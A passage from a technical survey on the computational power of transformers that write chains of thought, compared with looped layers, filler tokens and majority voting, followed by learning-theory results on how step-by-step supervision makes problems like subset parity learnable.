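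The model must find the right shuffle each time, but attention produces averages, so equal counts look different at different positions. A count of 3 appears as 3/10 at position 10 and as 3/20 at position 20. Merrill and Sabharwal's solution, which they call the layer-norm hash, pairs each average with 1/*i*, where *i* is the position, and applies layer normalization. The pairs (0.3, 0.1) and (0.15, 0.05) both point in the direction (3, 1), so normalization makes them identical. Different counts give different directions, so attention can find an exact match.

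The same method lets a transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which moves a head along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time. Each token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved. The model doesn't store the tape, so to read the current cell, it adds up all the moves to find where the head is, then attends to the most recent earlier step at which the head was in the same place. The cell still holds the symbol written at that step, or its original content if the head hasn't been there before. The feed-forward network then looks up the machine's rule, and the model writes the next step. A computation of *t* steps therefore takes about *t* tokens.

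Conversely, an ordinary computer can simulate the transformer. Each new token requires a comparison with every earlier position, so simulating *t* tokens takes time (*n* + *t*)², apart from powers of log *n*. Transformers that generate polynomially many tokens therefore solve exactly the problems in P. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, this was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class.

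| Tokens written | What the model can solve | Known limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Problems in TC⁰ | TC⁰ |
| O(log *n*) | No more than with none | TC⁰ |
| O(*n*) | Every regular language; anything a Turing machine does in linear time | Time about *n*² and memory O(*n*) |
| O(*n*²) | Whether a path leads from one point to another along one-way roads | Time about *n*⁴ |
| Polynomial | Everything in P, including circuit evaluation | P |

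The last row also gives a limit. SAT has no chain of polynomial length unless P = NP.

These results leave open whether a slightly longer chain always lets a model solve more problems, but Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove that it does in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*. For any reasonable number of reasoning steps *r*(*n*) of at least *n*, and every ε > 0, some problem is solvable with *r*(*n*)¹⁺ᵋ steps but not with O(*r*(*n*)). They start from the two simulations above. A Turing machine can simulate a chain of *t* tokens in at most about *t*³ steps, and a chain of *t*⁹ tokens can simulate *t*⁹ steps of a Turing machine. By a classical theorem, Turing machines can solve more problems in *t*⁹ steps than in *t*³, so a model can solve more problems with *t*⁹ tokens than with *t*.

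To narrow the gap, Le and colleagues suppose that increasing the number of steps from *r* to *r*^(1 + ε) brings no gain. They then pad the input with meaningless symbols. The same number of steps is now a smaller function of the input length, so the assumption also rules out a gain from *r*^(1 + ε) to *r*^(1 + 2ε). Repeating this eventually contradicts the gap between *t* and *t*^9. The theorem does not depend on any unproven conjecture, but it does not show that any familiar problem requires the extra steps. The method also fails for chains shorter than the input.

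### One set of weights for all lengths

Unlike the other simulation, the construction of Li and colleagues is non-uniform. It stores the circuit in the position encodings, so each input length gets a different model. This matters for easy-to-hard generalization because a model that handles 5-bit inputs in this way contains no information about the circuit for 200 bits. With reasoning chains of polynomial length, these models solve everything in P/poly, the class of problems with polynomial-size circuits. P/poly contains P, but also some problems that no computer program can solve.

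Merrill and Sabharwal's construction is uniform, meaning that one set of weights runs the same machine on inputs of any length *n*, although the precision grows with log *n*. If training on short inputs found exactly these weights, the model would also be right on long ones, so this construction makes easy-to-hard generalization possible in principle.

The uniform proof uses an idealized transformer with average-hard attention, in which each position attends only to positions before it and layer normalization applies to selected parts of a vector. Later work comes closer to real models. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) prove that softmax transformers can also carry out any computation, given a long enough chain of reasoning steps and position encodings that depend on relative distance. Their proof uses an extension of C-RASP, the language of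 counting programs. Transformers are predicted to generalize to longer inputs on tasks that C-RASP can express.

Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, also use softmax, and round both the activations and the attention weights, but depth and width must then grow with the logarithm of the context length. If the model summarizes its chain as it goes, its size has to grow only with the logarithm of the memory that the computation uses, not of its running time. The model can therefore be much smaller for a search that runs for a long time but uses little memory.

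### Arithmetic and dynamic programming

Feng and colleagues apply the theory to chains that resemble a person's written working. Their first task is to evaluate an arithmetic expression, with all numbers taken modulo a prime so that each fits in one token. Modulo 11, the chain for 7 × (3 + 5) is 7 × 8 and then 1, because 56 leaves a remainder of 1. Each line does one operation and copies the rest of the expression. Their second task is to solve *m* linear equations in *m* unknowns by eliminating one unknown at a time.

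If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can directly answer arithmetic problems or equations of every size. When the model writes out its steps, five layers are enough for arithmetic and four for equations, with five heads per layer and constant width. Writing out the whole solution needs a smaller model than giving only the answer, because each line is easy to compute from the line before.

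They extend this to dynamic programming, a method that splits a problem into overlapping subproblems and solves each from the answers to earlier ones. An example is edit distance, the smallest cost of turning one string into another by inserting, deleting and replacing letters. If *D*(*j*, *k*) is the cost for the first *j* letters of string *s* and the first *k* letters of string *t*, then

*D*(*j*, *k*) = min{ *D*(*j*, *k* − 1) + *a*, *D*(*j* − 1, *k*) + *b*, *D*(*j* − 1, *k* − 1) + *c*·[*s*ⱼ ≠ *t*ₖ] }

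where *a*, *b* and *c* are the costs of the three edits and the bracket is 1 if the two letters differ. Each entry needs only three earlier entries and two letters. A transformer of constant size can therefore write out the table one entry at a time. Feng and colleagues prove this for every dynamic programming problem with polynomially many subproblems, each of which depends on a fixed number of earlier answers and input symbols, as long as a small network can compute each update and find the next subproblem. The proof simplifies the model by feeding its output vector straight back in, instead of a token from a fixed vocabulary.

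Some of these problems don't need a chain. The only one that Feng and colleagues prove impossible for a fixed-depth model without a chain, again assuming TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, is deciding whether a grammar generates a given string.

### How short a chain can be

All the constructions so far give a sufficient length. Lower bounds are harder to prove, and nearly all of them apply to a restricted model of attention.

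*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri et al.) extends Hahn's method of fixing input bits to models that write a chain of thought. Let *H* be the number of heads per layer and *L* the number of layers.

1. Fix a small share of the input bits, as Hahn does, so that each vector depends on at most *c* of the bits that remain free.
2. Fix the bits that determine the first written token. Since each head looks at only one position, at most *cHL* bits are enough.
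3. Do the same for every other token. A chain of *T* tokens uses up at most *cHLT* bits.

If *T* is much smaller than *n*, most bits are still free after this, but the answer can no longer change. Flipping any free bit changes the parity, so the chain for parity must grow in proportion to *n*. The obvious chain, which writes the parity of each prefix, is therefore optimal up to a constant factor. That factor can be large. If *cHL* were 500 and 90,000 of 100,000 bits were free after the first step, the proven minimum would be only 180 tokens.

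The method also gives linear bounds for other tasks whose answer is sensitive to many parts of the input. One is computing the middle bit of the product of two *n*-bit numbers. The school method of multiplication takes about *n*² tokens, but Amiri and colleagues give a chain of about *n* log *n* based on the Fourier transform. Another is reachability, which asks whether a path leads from one vertex of a graph to another. A graph can encode parity with two vertices for each prefix, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far", and edges that cross over at every 1. For regular languages, either the language is in AC⁰ and hard attention needs no chain, or the chain must have linear length.

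*Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) proves that a one-layer transformer with hard attention needs exactly *k* written reasoning steps to compose *k* functions, and *k* steps to find the *k*-th 1 in a string. Deeper models can do better on such lookups, since the doubling trick lets them follow *k* hops in about log₂ *k* layers without writing any steps.

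Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, limit the flow of information instead. Their model, BAPO, cuts the text at an arbitrary point. For each new token, only an *a*-bit summary and *b* individually chosen tokens can cross from the part before the cut to the part after it, with *a* and *b* fixed. Parity is easy here because a one-bit summary can hold the parity of everything before the cut. Majority is hard because the summary would have to hold a count.

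Tomlinson and colleagues prove that majority needs a number of tokens proportional to *n*. They build more than 2ᵃ beginnings of the text, so two must have the same summary, and add decoy tokens that attract the attention. The model then receives the same information in both cases, so it writes the same chain and gives the same answer, although the right answers differ. They also prove linear lower bounds for reachability and for finding three numbers whose sum is divisible by a given number. The BAPO model cannot yield a stronger bound, because it can solve any problem once it has copied out its input.

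| Task | Type of model | Tokens needed | Tokens known to be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of *n* bits | Hard attention | order of *n* | order of *n* |
| Middle bit of a product of *n*-bit numbers | Hard attention | order of *n* | order of *n* log *n* |
| Reachability, *V* vertices and *E* edges | Hard attention | order of *E* log *V* | order of *E* log *V* |
| Composition of *k* functions | Hard attention, one layer | *k* | *k* |
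| Majority of *n* bits | BAPO | order of *n* | order of *n* log *n* |
| Reachability | BAPO | order of *E* | order of *V*² |

The last column for the BAPO rows uses a stricter version of the model without the copying loophole.

Parity and majority show how much such bounds depend on the model. Softmax transformers with enough precision can compute parity in two layers with no chain, and small trained transformers learn majority without one. Yet Tomlinson and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 did no better than guessing on majority with reasoning turned off, and that with reasoning on, its token count grew roughly linearly with input length, up to 101 items. This is consistent with the bound but does not confirm it, since a model may write more than it needs. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic type of transformer could learn much shorter chains, and their bounds cover only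 the worst case.

*Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) proves that a one-layer state-space model needs on the order of √(*n* log *n*)/(*dp*) reasoning steps to compose functions repeatedly, if the layer passes on *d* numbers of *p* bits. With 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, that bound is less than one step until *n* exceeds 100 million.

### Shorter chains in hybrid models

Some recent language models, such as Qwen3-Next, alternate attention layers with recurrent layers called DeltaNet, which update a fixed-size state at each token. In *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, Steifer shows that this mixture can replace a long chain of reasoning steps. The prompt lists *n* bits and then an index *j*, and the model must determine whether bit *j* differs from the parity of all the bits. At constant precision, one DeltaNet layer followed by two attention layers does this with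 no chain and a width of O(log *n*). The recurrent layer tracks the parity, the first attention layer finds *j*, and the second retrieves the bit.

To compute the parity of *n* bits, attention alone needs a chain whose length is at least some fixed power of *n*. As in the argument for logarithmic chains, the proof uses a circuit that tries all possible chains in parallel. It then applies Håstad's bound on the size of circuits for parity. If the circuit has depth *k*, the chain length must grow at least as fast as *n* to the power 1/(*k* − 1), because shorter chains would make the circuit too small to compute parity. The exponent is tiny for deep models. With *k* = 41 and a million bits, *n* to the power 1/40 is only about 1.4.

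DeltaNet alone fails for a different reason, which no chain of reasoning steps can fix. By the time it reads the index *j*, it has already compressed the bits into its state, and everything it writes afterwards depends only on that state and the index. At most two lists of *n* bits give the same answers for every *j*, so the state must hold at least *n* − 1 bits. A single head with a 128 × 128 state of 16-bit numbers holds 262,144 bits, so this limit matters only for very long lists.

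Neither lower bound relies on a conjecture. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) also proves that hybrids can do tasks that neither pure type can. However, its proof is for logarithmic precision, where its bound for attention relies on a conjecture. Steifer's bound for attention depends on constant precision.

### Finding the chain and affording it

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their simulations do not imply that training will find the weights that carry them out. On harder instances, a model's reasoning chains will usually be longer than any it saw in training, so the problems with unfamiliar positions recur.

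The other obstacle is the amount of computation. Merrill and Sabharwal expect a polynomial number of passes through a large model to be impractical in many cases. The table of edit distances for two strings of 1,000 letters has about a million entries. For the linear equations of Feng and colleagues, five unknowns already take roughly 500 tokens. Eliminating each of *m* unknowns means rewriting up to *m* equations with up to *m* terms each, so the length grows about as *m*³, and 50 unknowns would take around half a million tokens. Because of attention, each token also takes more computation as the text gets longer.

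The proofs assume that the model writes every token correctly. If a real model got each token right with probability 99.99%, independently of the others, and never corrected itself, it would write a chain of 20,000 tokens without a mistake only 14% of the time.

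## Repeated layers, filler tokens and parallel samples compared

Writing out reasoning steps adds serial depth one token at a time, which is slow, and one wrong token can lead to errors in the rest of the chain. A model can also use more computation for an answer by repeating its layers, processing filler tokens or making several attempts in parallel. Of these three, only repeating layers adds serial depth. Filler tokens and parallel attempts add parallel computation, so they help with a different kind of hard problem.

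### Loops and written steps

A looped transformer feeds the output vectors of a block of layers back into the same block, so every position keeps its whole vector. A written reasoning step passes only a single token back to the first layer. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 16-bit numbers, one loop passes on about 65 million bits, compared with about 17 bits for a written token.

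This difference matters for directed connectivity, the problem of whether one point can be reached from another along one-way roads. A looped model can solve it for *n* points with about log₂ *n* loops, given enough filler tokens. If the model writes O(log *n*) tokens instead of looping, it stays in TC⁰, because a polynomial-size circuit can check every possible chain of that length in parallel, though it could not check every possible set of vectors that one loop might pass to the next. Since directed connectivity is complete for NL, logarithmically many written steps cannot solve it unless TC⁰ = NL.

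Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, extend this comparison to larger numbers of steps. They represent a computation as a network of operations, such as a circuit. A looped model can do all the operations on one level at the same time, so it needs about as many loops as there are levels. A circuit with 200 levels of 100 gates therefore needs about 200 loops, instead of 20,000 written tokens. However, the looped model must be wider for larger circuits, so its number of parameters grows with the size of the circuit.

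The class TCᵏ is defined like TC⁰, except that the depth of the circuits may grow as (log *n*)ᵏ. Xu and Sato prove that (log *n*)ᵏ loops, with polynomial width and O(log *n*) bits of precision, solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ. The same number of written steps can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. This is because the chain can be cut into blocks of log *n* steps, and a circuit of constant depth can replace each block by trying all its possible contents. Only (log *n*)ᵏ⁻¹ blocks then have to run in sequence. For an input of about 1,000 tokens and *k* = 2, 100 written steps become ten blocks of ten. With equal numbers of steps, loops are therefore strictly more powerful than written steps if TCᵏ⁻¹ ≠ TCᵏ, which nobody has proved.

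Xu and Sato prove the same result for continuous thoughts, where the model feeds its last vector back as the next input instead of choosing a token. A wide enough vector can hold the results of a whole level of the circuit.

Together, the classes TCᵏ make up NC, the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in polylogarithmic time. Polylogarithmically many loops therefore cannot solve circuit evaluation, or any other P-complete problem, unless NC = P. One loop per level is enough for circuit evaluation, however, and polynomially many loops can solve everything in P. Loops reduce the number of steps most on problems that parallelize well, such as composing shuffles. In the circuit above, they reduce it only by a factor of 100, the number of gates on each level.

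Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, prove that *m* loops can always reproduce *m* written steps, provided that the original model always writes its top-rated token. The construction works as follows:

1. Append *m* filler tokens to the input, one for each token that the original model would write.
2. In loop *t*, run the original model's layers but leave every position before the *t*-th filler token unchanged.
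3. Use attention to copy each position's output to the next position, where it becomes input for the next loop.
4. Use the feed-forward network to turn the output into the vector of the chosen token, as if the model had written the token and read it back.

This shows that loops are at least as powerful as written steps, but not that they need less computation. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 1,000 steps, each loop processes 2,000 positions, so 1,000 loops process two million. A model that writes the steps and stores its earlier results processes about 2,000 in total. *Looped Transformers*, a survey (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026), also points out that the construction uses extra positions, wider vectors and more attention heads, so the loops alone do not account for its power. It recommends experiments that vary the number of loops and the number of extra positions separately.

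The repeated block can be a single layer. Saunshi and colleagues construct one that composes *n* shuffles in ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ loops. By their formulas, 200 shuffles require 8 loops, vectors of 48 numbers and a feed-forward network with 14,442 units. Because the vectors get longer as *n* grows, a model built for 5 shuffles would have vectors too short for 200. Merrill and Sabharwal's looped construction needs more layers but keeps the same weights at every length, as easy-to-hard generalization requires.

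### Accuracy and cost in small models

Xu and Sato also trained small models to compare the two methods. On sequences of 64 permutations, the looped model scored 0.8% with four loops, which is no better than guessing, and 100% with six. Pairing 64 permutations also takes six rounds, since log₂ 64 = 6. The model that wrote its steps scored 0.8% with 16 steps and 100% with 32. On arithmetic expressions, the looped model scored 99.4% with four loops, and the model that wrote its steps scored 82.5% with 64 steps. On the other two tasks, the most accurate models wrote 64 steps. They scored 94.8% on edit distance, compared with 90.7% for eight loops, and 100% on graph connectivity, compared with 99.0% for looping.

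A loop and a written step require different amounts of computation. If the two models had layers of the same size, six loops over 64 positions would process 384 positions, while reading 64 tokens and writing 32 would process 96. Xu and Sato argue that the comparison is still fair for running time. Processors handle all positions in a loop in parallel, whereas a model writing a token spends much of its time fetching stored vectors from memory.

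The methods also differ in memory use. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, Chen (2026) found that extra loops left a small model's peak memory unchanged, while its running time grew only in proportion to the number of loops. By contrast, each token a model writes adds vectors that it must store for later attention. Looped models can lose this advantage when they generate long texts, because some designs store separate vectors for each loop, as Le, Doan and colleagues describe.

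### Where written steps have an advantage

A model that samples its tokens at random can use written steps to run randomized algorithms. For example, such an algorithm can estimate how many settings of some variables satisfy at least one of several AND conditions. Counting these settings exactly is generally infeasible, but the randomized algorithm can get within any chosen percentage of the true count in polynomial time, with a small chance of failure. No known deterministic algorithm achieves this accuracy in polynomial time.

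A looped model computes deterministically until it outputs a token, so it cannot draw such samples before then. Xu and Sato prove that a model that samples written steps can solve some approximate counting problems that a looped model cannot solve with polynomially many loops. The proof assumes that some counting problems of a common recursive type have an efficient randomized approximation but no efficient deterministic one. The result extends to drawing solutions at random. When they trained models to produce random colourings of a graph, the model with written steps came closer to choosing all valid colourings equally often, while the looped model favoured a smaller set.

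The assumption conflicts with what many complexity theorists expect, which is that randomness adds no essential power to polynomial-time algorithms. In its usual strong form, that expectation implies every such randomized approximation has a deterministic counterpart. The recent proof that randomness adds no power in logarithmic memory does not settle the question. Even if the assumption holds, the advantage comes from the randomness rather than from writing out steps, since a looped model could run the same algorithms if its input included random bits.

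Written steps may also be better for exact calculation. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, report that models whose intermediate steps stay as vectors score 97.0% on ProsQA, a test that rewards exploring alternatives, but only 34.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They attribute the gap to how firmly the model commits to one option at each step. Firm commitment hinders exploration but keeps a calculation exact, where weak commitment would let errors build up. Writing a token forces a commitment. Chen considers this a weakness, because all later tokens must build on the choice, whereas later computation can still correct a vector. The two scores come from different tests, so they do not by themselves show that written steps would do better on GSM8K.

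### Why filler tokens add width

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, are known before the model starts, so it processes them all in the same forward pass as the prompt. Unlike tokens the model generates, they carry no results back to the first layer. The number of layers therefore limits the longest chain of operations, however many dots are added.

Filler tokens do provide more places to store results and more computations per layer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, prove that with polynomially many filler tokens, fixed-depth transformers solve exactly the problems in uniform TC⁰. Earlier work had shown only that this class was an upper limit on what they could solve.

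The proof uses logical formulas about positions in a text, with quantifiers such as "for some position" and "for most pairs of positions". By a classical theorem, these formulas describe exactly the problems in uniform TC⁰. A formula with *k* variables needs *n*ᵏ filler tokens, one for each way to assign positions to the variables. Take the question of whether one letter fills more than half of a text. The answer is yes if, for some position *i*, most positions *j* hold the same letter as *i*. The model can check this in three stages:

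1. The filler token for each pair (*i*, *j*) checks whether the two letters match.
2. It then averages the results of all tokens with the same *i*, and checks whether the average exceeds one half.
3. It averages those answers over all *i*, and checks whether the average is above zero.

A text of 100 letters needs 10,000 filler tokens and one of 1,000 letters needs a million, but the number of stages stays the same.

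Without filler tokens, attention compares about *n*² pairs of positions per layer, and some problems in TC⁰ may need more parallel work than that. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* conjectures that modestly sized transformers without filler tokens cannot solve every problem in TC⁰, unless larger circuits in that class solve no more problems than smaller ones.

Filler tokens can also save layers that a decoder needs only because its positions cannot attend to later text. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a decoder with ℓ layers and ℓ*n* filler tokens can imitate a model of the same depth whose positions attend to the whole text. The filler tokens form ℓ blocks of *n*, and each block attends to the results of the previous block, which come earlier in the text. A decoder can therefore compose *L* functions in O(log *L*) layers even when the query comes last, which otherwise takes *L*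 + 1 layers at small width.

Transformers that combine polynomially many filler tokens with (log *n*)ᵏ loops solve exactly the problems in uniform TCᵏ, for every *k* ≥ 1. To prove this, Merrill and Sabharwal first show that fixed-depth models with filler tokens can translate any problem in NL into directed connectivity, which logarithmically many loops then solve. With this ability, the model can work out the wiring of any circuit in uniform TCᵏ and then evaluate the circuit level by level.

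Merrill and Sabharwal use average-hard attention, but *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* proves the same result for softmax attention, provided the model can sharpen its attention as texts get longer. With constant precision, the model reaches only ACᵏ, the corresponding class without majority gates. Precision beyond O(log *n*) bits adds no power, so a model with extra computation available gains more from additional loops than from higher precision.

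The best-known experiment on filler tokens predates these proofs. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on 3SUM, the problem of finding three items in a list that add up to zero. The items were short vectors. The model learned the task with filler tokens, but failed without them even after five times as many passes through the training data. A list of 14 items has 364 possible triples, and a model can check each one independently, so the task needs a lot of parallel work but little depth.

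One experiment tested whether a model trained with 184 filler tokens computed anything at those tokens, by freezing all but its last attention layer and retraining that layer to answer with fewer filler tokens. Accuracy rose with the number of filler tokens available, which suggests that the tokens held useful results. The failure without filler tokens does not prove that four layers cannot solve lists of this length, since training may have missed a solution. Attempts to make filler tokens useful in practice have had mixed results, according to Merrill and Sabharwal.

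### Many short attempts or one long one

A model can also answer the same question many times and take the most common answer. No attempt uses another's output, so the procedure is only as deep as one attempt plus the vote. The vote adds very little depth, because majority gates can count the answers.

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a graph task. The graph has two disconnected parts with the same structure. The model receives a shuffled list of edges, a starting point and two targets, and must determine which target is in the same part as the starting point. A random guess is right half the time.

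The theorem assumes that TC⁰ does not contain L. Under this assumption, one chain of polynomial length can solve every instance, but a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length cannot, because the chains and the vote together still fit into a TC⁰ circuit. On some graphs, the vote is correct barely more than half the time.

For longer chains, they replace the transformer with a simpler model of search, which can only look up the neighbours of one point in the graph at a time. If each part is a single path of *L* edges, *L* − 1 lookups are enough. An attempt with at most (*L* − 2)/2 lookups is right exactly half the time, and a vote among any number of such attempts is no better.

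Their second type of graph, the bridge graph, has *d* intersections in a row. A short path of *l* edges and a long path of 2*l* edges connect each intersection to the next, and the search cannot tell them apart in advance. With *d* = 400 and *l* = 3, the shortest route has 1,200 edges. By their bounds, one attempt with 2,880 questions succeeds at least 99.97% of the time. An attempt with 1,440 questions beats guessing by at most about six in a million, so even a vote among a billion such attempts would be right at most about two times in three.

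These bounds apply to transformers only if each written step examines a limited part of the graph. Mirtaheri and colleagues have not proved this, but they tested its predictions on small four-layer transformers. They trained the models on three types of written solution, with the same number of training tokens for each: the shortest path, a path found by search, and the full record of a depth-first search, including its wrong turns. On graphs with a depth of 5 (their measure of the number of intersections), the written route was valid 100% of the time after training on full searches, 11.16% after training on paths found by search, and 0% after training on shortest paths.

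The model trained on shortest paths succeeded about as often as random choices at the intersections would find the shortest path. That chance is 1 in 3 × 4ᵈ⁻¹ for depth *d*. At *d* = 5 it is 1 in 768, so about 530 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. Each further intersection multiplies the number of attempts needed by four, but adds only about ten points to a full search.

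Three language models with 32 billion parameters followed the same pattern on a smaller bridge graph. They needed roughly a thousand tokens per attempt to do better than guessing, and voting helped only beyond that point. Mirtaheri and colleagues also lengthened a small model's chains by repeatedly retraining it on its own correct solutions. Over four rounds, its share of valid routes at depth 3 rose from 21.16% to 92.02%.

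Once each attempt is long enough, running more attempts can be a better use of computation than making each one longer. Extra attempts compensate for random errors but not for a lack of depth. If a chain of 20,000 tokens has no mistakes 14% of the time, 20 independent attempts will include a correct one about 95% of the time, and a reliable checker could pick it out. Short attempts with a checker can also solve a serial problem by guessing, but the number of attempts needed may grow exponentially, as it did on the bridge graphs.

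The table compares the methods for a fixed set of layers and O(log *n*) bits of precision.

| Method | Serial depth added | Class reached | Main cost | Hard instances it can unlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T* written tokens | Up to *T* forward passes | TC⁰ if *T* is O(log *n*); P if *T* is polynomial | *T* passes in sequence; stored vectors accumulate | Long serial computations, including circuit evaluation |
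| *T* loops, with filler tokens | *T* passes through the block | TCᵏ if *T* is (log *n*)ᵏ; P if *T* is polynomial | Every loop recomputes every position | Long sequences of shuffles and large graphs in few loops; circuit evaluation with one loop per level |
| Polynomially many filler tokens | None | TC⁰ | A longer text, processed in parallel | Wide searches with short checks, such as 3SUM |
| Polynomially many attempts of constant length, with a vote | Only the vote | TC⁰ | Many separate runs | Problems that one attempt already solves more often than not |

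## Learning a hard problem from easy steps: the learning theory

A chain of thought can turn one hard instance into many easy ones. To compose 200 shuffles, a model that writes its steps combines the current order with the next shuffle 200 times, and composing 5 shuffles takes the same operation 5 times. A model that learned this operation from short sequences could solve long ones by repeating it, and nobody would have to label a long sequence. Limited depth would not prevent this, since each forward pass computes only one step. The earlier constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training has to find them, and the reduction works only under four conditions:

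1. Each step depends on only a few tokens. The next order depends on the current order and one shuffle, which gives 120 × 120 = 14,400 cases, however long the sequence is.
2. The step follows the same rule at every length. A circuit with different wiring for each input length has no such rule.
3. The model can find the inputs of a step in new places. At step 180 it has to fetch the 180th shuffle, even if no training sequence had more than five.
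4. Each step is accurate enough that errors do not ruin a long chain.

Theorems about learning with a chain of thought usually prove some of these conditions and assume the others.

### Parity with and without steps

A model that writes out its steps can find the parity of a 200-bit string by keeping a running parity and flipping it at every 1. Each step depends only on the current parity and the next bit, so there are four possible cases. The steps for a 200-bit string only repeat these cases, and all four appear in the string 0101, whose running parities are 0, 1, 1, 0: parity 0 then bit 0 gives 0, 0 then 1 gives 1, 1 then 0 gives 1, and 1 then 1 gives 0.

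Without intermediate steps, each training example is a whole string and its answer. Every bit can reverse the answer, so even after seeing all but one bit of a random string, the chance that the number of 1s is odd is still one half. A model can try to count the 1s, so most theorems use a harder version called subset parity, in which only some of the bits affect the answer and the learner does not know which. If 32 of 64 bits matter, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets.

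The difficulty comes from gradient descent rather than the amount of data. Each labelled string rules out about half of the wrong subsets, so 70 strings nearly always leave only the right one, and solving a system of linear equations finds it quickly. Gradient descent instead uses the gradient to repeatedly move the weights in the direction that most reduces the average error. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) starts from an earlier bound on how much the gradient depends on the right subset. The parities of any two subsets agree on exactly half of all strings, so the gradient is almost the same whichever subset is right. With *M* possible subsets, the part of the gradient that depends on the right one has an average squared length of at most *F*²/*M*, where *F* limits how strongly the model's output reacts to its weights. For 32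 out of 64 bits, that part is typically less than a billionth of *F*, and small rounding errors can hide it.

Kim and Suzuki extend this argument to finite training sets, where the guarantee is weaker. With *d*^(11 + ε) strings of *d* bits, gradient descent needs more than roughly *d*^(ε/4) updates to make real progress. For 64 bits, 64¹¹ already exceeds the number of different strings, so the theorem describes how the difficulty grows but does not settle the 64-bit case. It also allows for the worst possible errors in the gradient. They tested the 64-bit case directly by training a one-layer transformer on 100,000 strings, in which 32 of the 64 bits counted, and grading only its final answer. Although the model could compute 30 intermediate values before answering, after training it gave nearly the same output for every string.

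### Labels for every step

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that labelled steps make subset parity learnable. They arrange the relevant bits in a binary tree. The lowest labels are the parities of pairs of bits, the next are the parities of groups of four, and the last is the answer. With 32 relevant bits, there are 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 31 labels. During training the network always reads the correct earlier steps instead of its own outputs, a method called teacher forcing.

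The theorem covers a simple recurrent network. The examples, updates and width the network needs grow polynomially with the length of the sequence, but exponentially with the number of tokens each step depends on. Each label in the tree depends on two tokens, so the bound stays polynomial and the task is learnable. Answering directly takes a single step that depends on half the input, so the bound becomes exponential.

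Wies and colleagues extend the result to every problem in P by labelling the output of each gate in a circuit that solves the problem. For some of these problems, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time learner given only the answers can beat guessing. In their experiments, a transformer the size of BERT-base, an early language model, easily learned 32-bit subset parity with labelled steps but learned nothing in over two million updates without them.

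Kim and Suzuki prove that with teacher forcing, a one-layer transformer can learn subset parity in a single update. With bits written as +1 and −1, a parity is a product. At first, attention spreads evenly over all earlier positions. The gradient for step *m* contains averages of *x*ₘ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ, the label multiplied by two earlier values. If *i* and *j* are the two inputs of step *m*, this product is 1 in every example. For any other pair, it is −1 about as often as +1, so the average is close to 0. With somewhat more than *d*² examples, the correct pair's average is clearly larger than the others at every step, and one large update shifts attention to the correct pairs.

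Neither theorem shows that learning transfers to longer problems. In Kim and Suzuki's model, attention depends only on positions and has separate weights for each step, so what the model learns about step 5 doesn't help at step 50. Wies and colleagues also allow a different rule at each position. In both cases, someone has to label the steps of training problems as long as those in the test.

### One rule for all steps

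A language model uses the same weights in each forward pass, so a single rule produces every token. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, study how much this helps learning. They measure the richness of a class of rules by its VC dimension *D*, the largest number of inputs on which the rules can produce every combination of yes-or-no answers. For chains of *T* steps, the number of training examples needed grows at most as *D* log *T* if the learner sees the steps. If the learner sees only the final answers, the number can grow as *DT*. The number also grows in proportion to *T* if each step may follow a different rule, even if the learner sees the steps.

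The log *T* comes from counting the different ways the rules can behave on the training examples. A set of *m* visible chains contains *mT* places where the rule picks a token, and rules of VC dimension *D* can behave in at most (*emT*/*D*)ᴰ different ways on that many inputs, where *e* ≈ 2.72. The number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of this count. If the steps are hidden, about 2ᵀ different continuations might have followed each question, so 2ᵀ replaces *T* in the count and log *T* becomes *T*.

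Later work removed the logarithm. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) proves that with visible steps, the number of examples need not grow with *T*, though the paper's bound can be exponential in *D*. With answers only, the number can grow with *T* at almost any rate between constant and linear, depending on the class of rules. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, 2026) proves the best possible bound for visible steps. In the worst case, learning to get a whole chain right takes no more examples than learning to get one token right, up to a constant factor. The proof uses a learning method that is far too slow to run.

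Learning longer chains takes no more training chains, even though longer chains offer more chances for error, because each one contains more instances of the step. From a thousand chains of 200 steps, a learner sees 200,000 instances and learns the step accurately enough for chains of that length. All these theorems assume that training and test chains have the same length and come from the same distribution. A thousand chains of 5 steps contain only 5,000 instances, so a learner trained on 5-step chains would need roughly 40 times as many chains to reach the same accuracy on 200-step chains, even if every step of a long chain resembled the steps of a short one.

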